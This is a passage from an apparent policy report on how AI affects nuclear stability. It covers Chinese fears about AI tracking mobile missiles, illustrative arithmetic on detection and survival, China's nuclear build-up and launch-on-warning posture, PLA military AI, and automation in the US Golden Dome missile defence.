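Other Chinese writers disagree about how serious the threat is. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* cites a 2021 commentary in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, warning that drone swarms could get through layered air defences and destroy China's means of retaliation. Scholars writing in a Chinese journal in 2020 were more sceptical, arguing that drones with conventional explosives are poor weapons against hardened silos, have less range than ballistic missiles, and would struggle to hunt launchers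 among mountains and caves. A paper from Tsinghua CISS describes a similar split over military AI in general. Some strategists expect a change as large as the arrival of nuclear weapons, while more cautious researchers see an "amplifier" for existing weapons.

### What the papers are worth as evidence

A research paper is good evidence of what its authors believe, or at least think worth publishing, but much weaker evidence of government policy. Noude points out that the Times review contains no official statement from Beijing and does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles.

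The papers are weakest as evidence about American capabilities. Saalman notes that Chinese academic work on this subject draws on Western writing, and the footnotes in Ding and Jiang show examples. They write that American stealth drones secretly drop sensors, and that software combines the sensors' data to show where mobile missiles wait and patrol. The source is a 2015 journal article by two American scholars, Austin Long and Brendan Green. A claim about secret Pentagon projects that use AI against nuclear missiles comes from a 2018 Reuters story. Their example of software that finds missile sites in satellite images comes from the University of Missouri, and that software looked for anti-aircraft sites. Such papers repeat American claims, so they don't give American officials independent confirmation that AI can find China's launchers.

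Researchers also have reasons to stress the danger. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that Chinese experts often cite their gap with the United States to justify faster spending on military AI. Ding and Jiang recommend that China improve its own AI warfare. The authors may still be sincere, and people at the Academy of Military Science presumably know more about China's launchers than civilian scholars do. But their papers are evidence of Chinese fear, and judging whether that fear is reasonable requires a separate analysis.

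### Keeping track of a moving launcher

A search for mobile missiles has three parts. First, sensors scan the area. Cameras on satellites and aircraft need daylight and clear skies, radar works at night and through cloud, and other receivers pick up radio signals. Then software sorts the images and marks objects that might be launchers. Finally, the searcher has to track each vehicle by recognising it when the sensors next observe it. If the searcher loses track of a vehicle, much of the work has to be repeated.

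The numbers in these examples are illustrative. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 km/h and nobody looks for it for an hour. It could then be anywhere within 40 km of its last known position, an area of about 5,000 km². If the next look comes after ten minutes, the launcher has gone less than 7 km and the area is about 140 km². Because the area grows with the square of the time between looks, making the gap six times shorter makes the area 36 times smaller. In practice a heavy launcher needs suitable roads and bridges, so a searcher with a good map would have less ground to cover.

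For an attacker, the gap runs from the last image of the launcher until the weapon arrives. If that image is ten minutes old when it reaches the analysts, they need 50 minutes to go through the images, and a missile then takes 30 minutes to reach the target, the launcher has had 90 minutes to move and could be anywhere in about 11,300 km². Software that sorted the images instantly would cut this to 40 minutes and about 2,200 km², which is still larger than Greater London. Shrinking the area further would take better hardware, namely a weapon that can be redirected in flight or wait overhead.

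The claim about 90 seconds fits into the same calculation. A launcher could drive 20 km if approving a strike took half an hour, but only 1 km if it took 90 seconds. A Chinese officer could reasonably find that alarming. The attacker would still have to find the launcher first, though, and its missile would still take time to arrive.

### Too many trucks

Because launchers are rare, even a detector with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a region contains 100,000 truck-sized objects, of which 200 are launchers. A detector that catches 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of everything else will find 190 launchers and miss 10. It will also flag 998 of the other 99,800 objects, so only about one alarm in six will be real.

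A better detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% instead of 1% would cut false alarms to about 100, and roughly two alarms in three would be real. The searcher could also check every alarm with a second sensor. If that sensor has the original error rates and errs independently of the first, only about 10 false alarms would remain. But the two sensors together would miss about 20 launchers instead of 10, and those launchers could still fire.

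Striking everything that set off an alarm in the first search would take at least 1,188 weapons, kill many truck drivers and leave 10 launchers untouched.

A launcher is easier to find if an analyst has tracked it since it left its base, because the analyst does not need to pick it out from 100,000 other vehicles. Launchers are therefore most exposed near their bases, and frequent images may help a searcher more than sharper ones.

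### The chance that nothing survives

If an attacker destroys each launcher with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that none of N launchers survives is N copies of p multiplied together, or p^N.

| Launchers (N) | Chance of destroying each one (p) | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.003% |
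| 100 | 0.99 | 1 | 37% |

A force with a 90 percent chance of destroying each launcher it attacks would have about one chance in 38,000 of destroying all of them if there were 100, and about one chance in eight if there were 20. This is one reason small arsenals cause more worry than large ones.

A high p is also hard to reach, because the attacker has to find the launcher, track it, get a weapon to it and destroy it. If each step works 95% of the time, p is only about 0.81. AI would help mainly with finding and tracking.

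The formula's weak point is the assumption that the outcome for each launcher is independent of the others. Real successes and failures come in groups. One stolen movement plan could expose every launcher in a brigade, and one software fault or a week of bad weather could hide them all.

Suppose that half the time the attacker has inside information and destroys each launcher with a probability of 0.99, and that the rest of the time the probability is 0.81. The average is still 0.90, but the chance that none of 100 launchers survives rises from 0.003% to about 18%. Nearly all of that 18% comes from the cases where the attacker has the information. In the other cases, about 19 launchers survive on average. At the extreme, if the attack destroyed either every launcher or none, an average probability of 0.90 would mean a 90% chance of no survivors, however many launchers there were.

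Grouped errors therefore make a first strike more of a gamble. Chinese planners have to worry about the 18%, while American planners would have to worry about the 19 launchers. Missiles from those launchers would still have to get past American missile defences, however.

The formula also gives a frightened state a reason to build more launchers. To keep the chance of losing everything below 1%, a state needs 44 launchers if p is 0.90 and 459 if p is 0.99. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the American foreign policy institute FPRI, also warns, without giving numbers, that a state could offset better tracking by building more nuclear forces. A planner who suspects that American software has raised p from 0.90 to 0.99, and cannot check, can argue for about ten times as many launchers.

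N is the number of separate targets. Counting warheads instead can mislead, because several warheads on one missile are a single target until the missile is launched. China's roughly 320 desert silos add many targets. Their positions are known, so they protect the force by making an attacker use weapons on them.

### Ways to hide

Launcher crews will try to lower p, for example by using decoys. Suppose an attacker has 100 weapons and faces 100 launchers and 100 decoys that it can't tell apart. Even if every weapon destroys its target, about 50 launchers will survive on average. But good decoys are hard to make. An inflatable truck may pass for a launcher on camera, but it also has to resemble one on radar and heat sensors, and at some point it has to move.

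A searcher tracking a mobile launcher loses sight of it when it enters a tunnel, and if the tunnel has several exits, the searcher does not know where it will come out. But the searcher can watch the entrances, and an attacker can try to block them.

Radio silence also helps, because satellites that listen for radio signals cannot detect a launcher that isn't transmitting. But it makes command harder, since the crew still has to receive orders and headquarters cannot easily confirm that a silent launcher is intact. A government that feared losing contact might be tempted to give crews more freedom to fire, which would bring back some of the danger the launchers were meant to reduce.

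Chen and Zhu suggested attacking the enemy's detection devices. Ding and Jiang list electronic warfare and laser weapons among the abilities China is developing to weaken American surveillance and command. Interfering with these systems is probably the most dangerous of the responses, because an American commander whose satellites suddenly stopped working could take it as the start of a nuclear attack, even if China only wanted to protect its launchers. Chen and Zhu themselves warned that such measures could cause accidental escalation.

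AI can also help hide missiles. Chen and Zhu mentioned adversarial networks, which are programs trained to produce false data that other software accepts as real. The 2021 *PLA Daily* commentary described a simpler trick, in which an adversary works out how a model weighs information and then chooses what to show or conceal. China has an advantage here because it controls what American satellites can photograph. It could also run detection software on images of its own launchers and change whatever gave them away.

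CNAS treats the balance between AI for attack and AI for defence as one of three main influences on nuclear risk, along with the role of humans and whether a system depends on a single AI component. For mobile missiles, the arithmetic seems to favour the hider, because the attacker has to succeed at every step against nearly every launcher and the hider needs only a few of those attempts to fail. But Chinese officers do not know which of their launchers American analysts have found, so they may still feel exposed even if the hiding works.

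Software that finds launchers also has a peaceful use. Saalman cites a scholar at Dalian Maritime University who argued in 2022 that AI could help check nuclear arsenals more efficiently under arms control agreements. But a tool good enough to verify a limit on mobile launchers would also help target them.

### Submarines

A government worried about its launchers can put more of its missiles at sea. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a submarine moves at 10 km/h and was last detected a day ago. It could be anywhere in about 180,000 km² of ocean. If an underwater drone could detect it from 5 km away, the searcher would need at least 2,300 drones to cover that area at one time, but only five to span a strait 50 km wide.

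Much of the Chinese debate is about this difference. The Jamestown Foundation reports that some analysts expect cheap underwater drones to watch the narrow passages that submarines must use, follow the ones they find and keep them out of certain areas. Others replied in 2020 that nobody could deploy enough drones to cover a wide stretch of sea. Both could be right, because drones may make it riskier for submarines to leave port or pass through a strait yet fail to find those already in the open ocean.

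China has more reason to worry than the United States. It has six missile submarines to America's 14, and a scholar at Beijing's University of International Relations wrote in a December 2024 article that China's perform worse than those of other nuclear powers. If two were at sea and an enemy had a 10% chance of sinking each, it would have a 1% chance of sinking both. If the chance of sinking each rose to 50%, the chance of sinking both would be 25%. China is still investing in missile submarines, and in July 2026 it test-launched a long-range missile from one. Longer-range missiles allow a submarine to stay in waters that its own navy protects.

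Christenson proposed mobile missiles for the United States out of a similar fear about the American fleet. China is also working on detection. Ding and Jiang cite a 2023 Chinese study on using radar to detect the tiny movements that underwater sound makes on the surface of the sea. Measuring such a signal is much easier than following a quiet submarine through ocean waves for weeks, and the warnings about missile submarines are still mostly forecasts.

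### Whether fear is enough

A country can arm against a capability that its rival does not have. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. The Soviet lead did not exist, but the warnings helped build support for a larger American missile force. Ding and Jiang, drawing on the Chinese arms control scholar Li Bin, argue that countries are more likely to arm in response to a sense of threat than to the threat itself, so exaggerated fear can produce an excessive response. Government Executive's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) describes a similar concern among experts convened by the research organisation RAND, who thought that better intelligence analysis could change what countries believe about their own nuclear forces.

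It is harder to show that fear of AI has already changed China's forces. Ding and Jiang give the DF-41, a mobile intercontinental missile, as an example of China's response to American threats to its second strike. Chinese state television described the missile in November 2017, seven months after the Pentagon set up Project Maven, its programme for analysing surveillance video with AI. Engineers must have designed the missile well before Maven began. Chinese experts had feared attack by accurate conventional weapons long before AI entered the discussion, and AI has added to that fear.

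China's arsenal may be growing for other reasons. Zhang (2026) argues in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that since the 1960s the size and shape of the force have followed the leadership's view of its main adversary. On that account, treating the United States as the main adversary could be reason enough to build more missiles, with or without AI. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, describes China's motives as still uncertain after the July missile test.

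Fear of AI probably matters more for China's future decisions than for the arsenal it has already built. It gives planners an argument for requesting more launchers than they otherwise would, and according to Noude's account of the Times review, it could make Beijing less willing to accept limits on its arsenal. The fear can have these effects even if the United States has no working system, because Chinese planners have to prepare years ahead for what American software might be able to do.

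CSET recommends that American military leaders weigh the drawbacks before developing a system that tracks Chinese mobile launchers autonomously. Even if they decided against it, they would have trouble convincing Beijing that they had. Inspectors can count silos and launchers, but as Ding and Jiang point out, military AI can be part of ordinary computing infrastructure and change faster than inspectors can assess it.

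## China: more warheads, faster warning and military AI

According to Zhang, China had about 290 nuclear warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. By January 2026 it had about 620. In the same years it dug hundreds of silos, improved its ability to detect incoming missiles and told its armed forces to prepare for wars fought with AI. The Chinese government began these changes at different times, and fear of American AI explains some of them much better than others.

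### What China has built

In 2021 several research groups, including a team at the Federation of American Scientists, revealed three new silo fields in China's deserts, with room for up to 320 intercontinental missiles. The missiles use solid fuel, so crews do not have to fuel them before launch. China is also more than doubling its silos for the older, liquid-fuelled DF-5, to about 50, according to Matt Korda of the Federation in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (2026). In a table in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the Federation estimates 601 warheads for China's whole force and about 19 more for missiles entering service.

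| Part of the force | Launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| DF-31B missiles for the new silos | 320 | 150 |
| Mobile intercontinental missiles (DF-31A/AG, DF-41) | 132 | 188 |
| Older DF-5 silo missiles | 23 | 71 |
| DF-26 mobile missiles, range 4,000 km | 300 | 100 |
| Submarine missiles (JL-3) | 72 | 72 |
| H-6N bombers | 20 | 20 |

The new silos are China's largest group of launchers, but China has probably made only about half the warheads it will need for them. The Pentagon believes China has loaded missiles into more than 100 of them. Korda's team has not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to confirm this, though Korda acknowledges that the Pentagon may have information from spies or intercepted messages. Even an empty silo helps protect the force if an attacker cannot tell that it is empty.

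The Pentagon also expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. China has added roughly 50 a year since 2019 and would need to add 75 to 95 a year to reach that number. The Pentagon reported slower production in 2024, but Korda considers the forecast increasingly plausible. Much may depend on plutonium, which China cannot currently make in large quantities. It is building two reactors at Xiapu that could supply more, and recent satellite images suggest that the first may be running. Zhang thinks a shortage of bomb material limits China less than outsiders often assume.

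The submarine test on 6 July 2026 was a limited advance. It showed that a Chinese submarine could fire a missile across an ocean, but probably not one that the fleet still relies on. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the missile, probably a JL-2, flew more than 7,200 km into the Pacific, the first time China had tested the type to its maximum range. From waters near China, a JL-2 could reach Alaska, Hawaii or India but not the continental United States. The Pentagon estimates that China has already replaced its deployed JL-2s with the JL-3, which has a range of over 9,000 km. Perry World House counts the test as China's third missile test in the Pacific, after one in the 1980s and another in 2024.

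### From warning to launch

China keeps most of its warheads in storage, away from their missiles. After an attack, crews would have to mount the surviving warheads before China could retaliate. This would be slow, and China would lose any warheads and missiles that the attack destroyed, but its leaders would not have to decide anything in the first half hour.

An early-warning counterstrike, China's version of launch on warning, would change this. Korda, citing the Pentagon, writes that China's Huoyan-1 infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and that an alert can reach a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then probably confirm the detection early enough for China to launch its own missiles before the attack lands.

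Suppose an American missile takes 30 minutes to reach a Chinese silo and the alert arrives after four minutes. If confirmation takes five minutes, and sending the order and firing take another six, China's leaders have 15 minutes to decide. A missile from a submarine might arrive in 15 minutes, in which case the same steps would leave them no time to decide. To keep the option of launching on warning, China would have to shorten those steps, and confirmation is an obvious candidate.

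Confirmation also catches false alarms. A country that plans to retaliate only after being hit will recognize a false alarm when no warheads arrive, but one that launches on warning must act before then and cannot recall its missiles. If China ordered a counterstrike because of a false alarm, it would be using nuclear weapons first, which it has promised never to do.

A nuclear order might also pass through few people. Saalman cites a 2024 report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American research centre, which concludes that such an order would most likely go directly from the Central Military Commission, the top military body, to the launch units. Skipping the regional commands saves time but also removes officers who might question a strange order.

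China cannot yet launch most of its force on warning. Kristensen and Korda's uncertain estimate of 34 deployed warheads implies that over 90% of China's warheads would not be on missiles when a warning came. But China is developing some of the capabilities it would need. In December 2024 the military fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, which would be useful practice for launching on warning, but also for retaliating after an attack.

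### Two sensors or one verdict

The United States and Russia require two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, a rule known as dual phenomenology. The rule is valuable only if the sensors make mistakes independently. Suppose satellites falsely report an attack once a year, and radars wrongly confirm one in 100 of those reports. Leaders would face a confirmed false alarm about once a century. If a fault common to both systems led the radars to confirm one report in ten, confirmed false alarms would occur about once a decade.

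Analysts disagree about whether China requires both satellites and radars to detect an attack before launching a counterstrike. Korda thinks China's system appears to be developing along American and Russian lines, if the Pentagon's account is right. Alex Lewis Richter and Makena Tom, in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (2026), think China probably lacks this safeguard, although it has both kinds of sensor. Outside observers can see the sensors but not the launch rules.

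Richter and Tom base their view on Chinese technical papers, many by researchers connected to the military, about using machine learning to fuse data from several sensors into one judgement. Fusion is faster, reduces random errors and keeps working if a sensor breaks. But if satellite data strongly indicate a launch and the radar detects nothing, the software may still produce a high combined score, and an officer who sees only the score will not know that the sensors conflict. Showing each sensor's result separately would fix this, and Richter and Tom would count evidence that China does so as a sign that it does have the safeguard.

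Richter and Tom also cite evidence about China's priorities. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that Chinese writers worried mainly about missing a real attack, whereas American analysts worried more about false alarms. Missing an attack is a natural worry for a country with a small arsenal, since one undetected strike could destroy most of its missiles. Richter and Tom also mention praise for a Rocket Force research director who had removed security measures that slowed command and control. Still, they admit that no outsider can judge with high confidence how China's rules work.

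Some Chinese experts think AI would make the system safer. They believe it could improve the data from warning sensors and distinguish real attacks from false alarms, giving leaders more time. The scholar at Dalian Maritime University who suggested using AI to verify arms control agreements also expected more reliable warning to reduce misjudgements.

Others fear the reverse. Lu Chuanying, a specialist in internet governance, argues that leaders in an emergency may doubt the output of a nuclear control system whose workings they cannot see. Jingdong Yuan reports similar worries in *China and AI-Military Integration* (2026), including biased or insufficient data, hacking, and how hard it is to predict what a rival's AI will do. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel at Tsinghua University, warned in 2024 that putting every major power's nuclear forces on higher readiness would make false alarms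 more likely. A 2021 article in *PLA Daily* used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation.

The optimists have a good case for familiar false alarms, such as sunlight on clouds, because engineers can collect thousands of examples. Their case is weaker for real attacks because no country has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack. Programmers have to train and test their software on simulations, and it may fail in situations the simulations did not include.

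The United States and China could also reduce false alarms without better software by telling each other about missile launches in advance, but the Pentagon reports that Beijing has shown no interest in a joint system for this. Telephone contact is unreliable. In late 2024 the Chinese military ignored a call request from the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025).

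### "Intelligentised" warfare

The modernisation stages of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, include "informatisation", connecting forces through digital networks so that they share information, and "intelligentisation", using AI and automation to interpret that information and act on it. Yuan explains that the PLA originally expected to finish informatisation before intelligentisation, but now wants to pursue both at once in time for its centenary in 2027. By 2035, its next milestone, it aims to have largely modernised, with AI as one of the main elements.

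Chinese military writers describe the purpose of military AI in terms of the OODA loop, an American model of combat in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. AI would speed up all four steps. It could pick out a ship in satellite images, estimate where it was heading, propose a weapon and guide a drone towards the ship. A commander who completed the loop first would keep forcing the enemy to react.

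Competition with the United States is part of the reason. The Pentagon notes that the PLA measures itself against a "strong enemy", meaning the United States. Chinese strategists also write of "overtaking on a curve", a driving metaphor for using a change, such as a new technology, to pass a rival that is otherwise hard to catch. Yuan judges that China has not yet overtaken the United States in military AI but is closing the gap quickly.

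The PLA would probably have adopted a good deal of AI even without the rivalry, because China has a large civilian AI industry and the government has a policy of drawing on civilian companies for military work. The rivalry better explains the deadlines and the choice of problems, such as finding American ships and submarines.

### Fielded systems, contracts and papers

The doctrine gives little information about what Chinese units actually have. The next table sorts Saalman's entries by strength of evidence and adds the missile tests reported in November 2026.

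| Area | In use or on trial | On order | Research, or only judged possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Jilin-1, with software that identifies objects | Image analysis and data fusion for satellites | |
| Missile warning | No named system | | Combining radar data; filtering out false alarms |
| Missiles | Reported tests of AI to evade defences | | Guidance for the DF-26 and hypersonic gliders |
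| Drones | Patrol drones, with an unclear role for AI | Parts for swarms | AI for the GJ-11 stealth drone |
| Undersea | | Autonomous underwater vehicles | Extra-large robot submarines |
| Decision support | DeepSeek's models for non-combat tasks | Contract with a firm that sells decision software | Simulated commanders for war games |

The strongest evidence concerns satellites. In April 2022, according to press reports that Saalman cites, China equipped Jilin-1, a commercial imaging satellite, with AI that identified small objects with 95% precision. The next month, an AI-equipped Chinese satellite tracked the aircraft carrier *USS Harry S. Truman*. But an aircraft carrier is far larger than a missile launcher and can't hide in a forest. The 95% precision would also be lower in a search for launchers, because they are rare.

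Most of the contracts date from 2020, and Saalman takes many of them from a CSET study of purchasing notices. They include underwater vehicles, a system for processing text in several languages, and communications and collision-avoidance equipment for drone swarms. The notices are better evidence than journal papers, because someone in the military wanted the product and had a budget. But they don't show that the supplier delivered it, that it worked or that a combat unit received it. After six years, some of these systems are probably in service and others have probably failed.

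Claims about AI in China's missiles need even more care. The summary of Saalman's survey lists the DF-26 among the weapons into which China has integrated AI, but in the chapter she writes only that AI pattern recognition would help the missile hit moving ships. She found no mention of AI in Chinese discussions of the JL-2 or JL-3 missiles.

The DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or nuclear warhead, and the Federation of American Scientists assumes that about a third of its launchers have a nuclear mission. Even if AI only helped the conventional version find ships, the missile would become more dangerous to the US Navy. American commanders would then have more reason to destroy DF-26 launchers early in a war, including some with nuclear warheads.

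China is also testing AI to help its missiles evade defences, Stanciuc reports, citing the New York Times review. A manoeuvrable missile could use AI to choose a new path when it detects an interceptor. A hypersonic glider, which steers through the upper atmosphere, has more room to do this than a warhead falling on a fixed arc. The testing suggests that China expects to face missile defences, since it would otherwise have little use for such software. Its technical progress is harder to judge, and even after a successful test China would be some way from having a missile that the Rocket Force trusts.

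The public evidence on AI for decision support is mostly about training and office work. The PLA uses models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for non-combat support. Military researchers have tested an experimental AI system on two commercial chatbots, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark, to teach it how unpredictable human opponents behave. The China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's warheads, has published AI research on materials and on simulating clouds of debris. This is similar to the American weapons laboratories' AI work, and neither is closely related to launch decisions. Saalman describes what AI would "ostensibly" add to nuclear command but does not identify a system in service.

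### Chips and borrowed models

China's military AI depends partly on American technology. In November 2026, a US commission said the PLA was seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, which many companies use to train and run large AI models, according to Stanciuc. The US restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Jacob Stokes of CNAS told The New York Times that the American lead in chips adds to Chinese worries about AI.

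Chinese military researchers have also reportedly used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to help train their own defence systems (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). Developers can often improve a weaker model by training it on a stronger one's answers, which takes fewer chips than building the stronger model.

The PLA's search for chips is good evidence of what it wants, but does not show a nuclear purpose, because the same processors can run a logistics program, a translation service or software that searches satellite images for submarines in port.

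### Why China is building up

Fear of American AI came too late to explain China's original decision about the size of its new nuclear force. Zhang, who draws on Chinese-language sources, dates the planned scale to Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16. Project Maven began in 2017, and Chen and Zhu's warning about mobile launchers appeared in 2018. China's national AI plan of 2017 mentioned nuclear power stations but not nuclear weapons. A Chinese defence white paper had already called for better early warning and faster response in May 2015. AI might still have influenced later choices, because China did not start on the three silo fields until about 2020 and could have changed the planned scale before then.

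Missile defence and accurate conventional weapons fit the timing better, since Chinese experts had worried about both for decades, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021). The two dangers also make each other worse. If an attack destroyed 90 of 100 missiles and defences then stopped half of the rest, only five would get through. But decades of worry alone cannot explain why China began building so quickly when it did. The Carnegie Endowment argues that China's leaders had long put other goals first, but changed their priorities as disputes with Western countries grew.

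Zhang gives a similar answer but goes further back. China designed its force of the 1980s mainly against the Soviet Union, and once it could hit Soviet cities it stopped building missiles and making bomb material. After 2011 its leaders came to see their main adversary as the United States, which the old force could barely reach. Lyle Goldstein, in *Raising the Minimum* (2022), likewise attributes the build-up at least partly to worsening relations and to American missile defence and nuclear doctrine. On these accounts, rivalry with the United States caused the build-up, but not mainly through AI.

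A possible war over Taiwan gives China another motive to expand its arsenal. The Pentagon believes the PLA's goals for 2027 include "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan and a "strategic counterbalance" against the United States, including in nuclear weapons. A larger arsenal could discourage Washington from threatening nuclear use if it intervened. The Pentagon also thinks China is probably seeking low-yield warheads, below 10 kilotons, which may be the best evidence for this motive. Such weapons would suit the DF-26 in a regional war but would do little to protect China's forces from a first strike. However, *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), from the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, warns that some American officials have assumed the worst about China's plans because Beijing reveals so little.

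The argument that China is seeking status rests partly on official language. China wants a "world-class" military by 2049, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) points to its declared aim of a "powerful strategic deterrent capability system". But if prestige were the main motive, China would probably try to match the American arsenal. A force of 1,000 warheads would be little more than a quarter of the American stockpile, and Zhang considers parity impossible for China. Prestige might better explain why China wants missiles on land, at sea and on aircraft than how many warheads it wants.

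Bureaucratic interest is the hardest of these motives to test. The Rocket Force gains money and influence from a larger arsenal, and some officials have profited from military contracts. The Pentagon attributes faults such as malfunctioning silo lids partly to corruption, and Chinese investigators have removed dozens of senior officers. This shows that people stole from the programme, but not that they persuaded Xi to start it. The purges also suggest he is willing to disrupt the Rocket Force when its interests conflict with his.

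Beijing denies that there is anything new to explain, stating in its November 2025 white paper on arms control that China keeps its forces "at the minimum level required for national security" and "never has and never will engage in any nuclear arms race". Saalman quotes the paper's description of a "lean and effective" force with early warning, command and control, rapid response and "missile penetration" (getting through defences). These capabilities fit the explanation based on missile defence and a first strike quite well. But the minimum rises whenever a rival gets better at destroying or intercepting missiles, so a government could double its arsenal several times and still sincerely say that it had only what it needed.

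That elasticity means AI could also affect the next stage of the build-up. Zhang expects the final size of China's force to depend heavily on which missile defences and counterforce weapons Washington builds. Chinese planners could cite American AI when they ask for more launchers without any change in official policy.

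## Missile shields: Golden Dome and India's Sudarshan Chakra

Since January 2025 the United States has been planning Golden Dome, a much larger set of missile defences than it has now. India announced its own national shield, Sudarshan Chakra, less than seven months after President Trump ordered the American one, but most of the Indian project has older and more local causes than the American plan.

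### Five tasks for a shield

An intercontinental missile burns its engines for three to five minutes, coasts through space for most of its flight and then drops its warhead through the atmosphere in about a minute. Defenders can try to hit it in any of these phases. For each attempt, they must detect the missile, track it, pick out the warhead, assign an interceptor and check whether it hit.

After infrared satellites detect the launch, other sensors have to track the missile much more precisely than a warning requires, because an interceptor needs the target's exact position at an exact time, which DefenseScoop calls fire-control data. Engineers could calculate the path of a warhead coasting through space long before machine learning. But a hypersonic glider changes course, so AI that has learned how gliders manoeuvre might help predict its path.

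Picking out the warhead, which engineers call discrimination, is probably the hardest task. Space has no air to slow light objects, so decoy balloons, the spent rocket stage and loose debris all travel alongside the warhead. AI could look for small differences in how the objects spin, cool or reflect radar. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for software to merge sensor data on space and missile threats. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) quotes the office's admission that existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects". AI also has a weakness here, because it learns from examples and the United States has probably seen few of the decoys that China or Russia would use in a war.

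The system must then assign interceptors to missiles. If each of 20 interceptors could go after any of ten missiles, there would be 10^20 possible plans, and within seconds some interceptors would no longer be able to reach their targets. Ordinary optimisation software can find a good plan without trying them all. AI might do it faster, or handle uncertain tracks better.

A defender can save interceptors by checking whether the first one hit before firing a second, if there is time. Suppose each interceptor hits 55% of the time. Firing two at each of ten missiles uses 20 interceptors and stops about 80% of the missiles. Firing the second only after a miss stops the same share but uses 14 or 15 interceptors on average. Fast software helps because it can leave time for the second shot.

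### Golden Dome in late 2026

For decades the United States built its homeland defences against a small attack by a country such as North Korea. Trump's order of 27 January 2025 called for protection against Russia and China as well. General Michael Guetlein, the Space Force officer in charge of Golden Dome, gave both countries' growing arsenals as reasons when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in April 2026. He pointed to China's new solid-fuelled missiles, its hypersonic gliders and its test of a weapon that enters a partial orbit before coming down (Guetlein, 2026, *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America*).

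In September he described a narrower starting point. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the first stage will connect existing systems by 2028 to protect against attacks by smaller states and against "decapitation", a surprise attack on the country's leaders. A second stage, due in 2035, would add lasers and new sensors. Trump had expected the whole system to be "fully operational before the end of my term", in January 2029, according to PBS's *Trump's Golden Dome estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026).

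Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion up to 2035. CBO, the budget office of the US Congress, estimated in May 2026 that a system matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The two figures cover different periods and probably different systems. Guetlein complains that outsiders do not understand his design, but the Pentagon has kept most of it secret and refused to brief CBO.

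About 60% of CBO's total would pay for interceptors in orbit. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* explains why so many are needed. An orbiting interceptor has to be close to the launch site to reach a missile before its engines burn out, and satellites in low orbit keep moving. CBO therefore assumed 7,800 interceptors, so that 20 would always be near enough to take two shots at each of ten missiles. Each satellite would last about five years, so the Pentagon would need roughly 30,000 over two decades.

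No such system exists yet. The Space Force has agreements worth up to $3.2 billion with 12 companies for prototypes. All 12 had passed a first round of ground tests by August 2026, though they did not all have to demonstrate the same things. Flight tests begin in 2027. Work on the command software, which a consortium of nine companies is helping to develop, is further along. The first two large tests focused on software and new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). The project's deputy director said in November that the command system had "passed with flying colors". DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) notes that details of the tests are hard to obtain.

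Funding problems may delay Golden Dome before technical ones do. The Pentagon requested most of the project's 2027 funding, $17.1 billion, through a special budget bill, but the Senate majority leader thinks the bill is unlikely to provide it. Senate appropriators have instead proposed $9.4 billion through the ordinary budget and want an independent cost estimate.

### Who fires the interceptors

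In March, Guetlein listed AI among the technologies that could make each interception cheaper, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. His written testimony in April did not mention it. By September he was saying that the command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and can move towards more automation as the threat accelerates, according to Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*.

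An industry executive told Defense One (2025) that software might recommend which missiles to intercept, with two people supervising work that now takes a dozen. They would be "on the loop", meaning they could stop the system but would no longer approve each step.

Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome and accept that nobody could approve each shot in a large attack. But they criticise the Pentagon for not saying who decides that the threat has accelerated, or which targets the software may then attack by itself. They want officials to write those rules in advance and rehearse them. Israel's civil-defence command already does something similar with its sirens, which can sound within seconds of a radar detection without anyone's approval.

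A mistaken interception can do more harm than a false siren because it could destroy a satellite launcher or a friendly aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which can engage targets automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Still, an automatic interceptor is much less dangerous than an automatic nuclear launch, and the 2022 American promise to keep a human in the loop covers only nuclear use. Missile defense could nevertheless affect a nuclear decision through shared sensor data. If the shield's software reports 50 incoming warheads, the president will probably be given the same number while deciding whether to retaliate.

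### Shields and the weakened force

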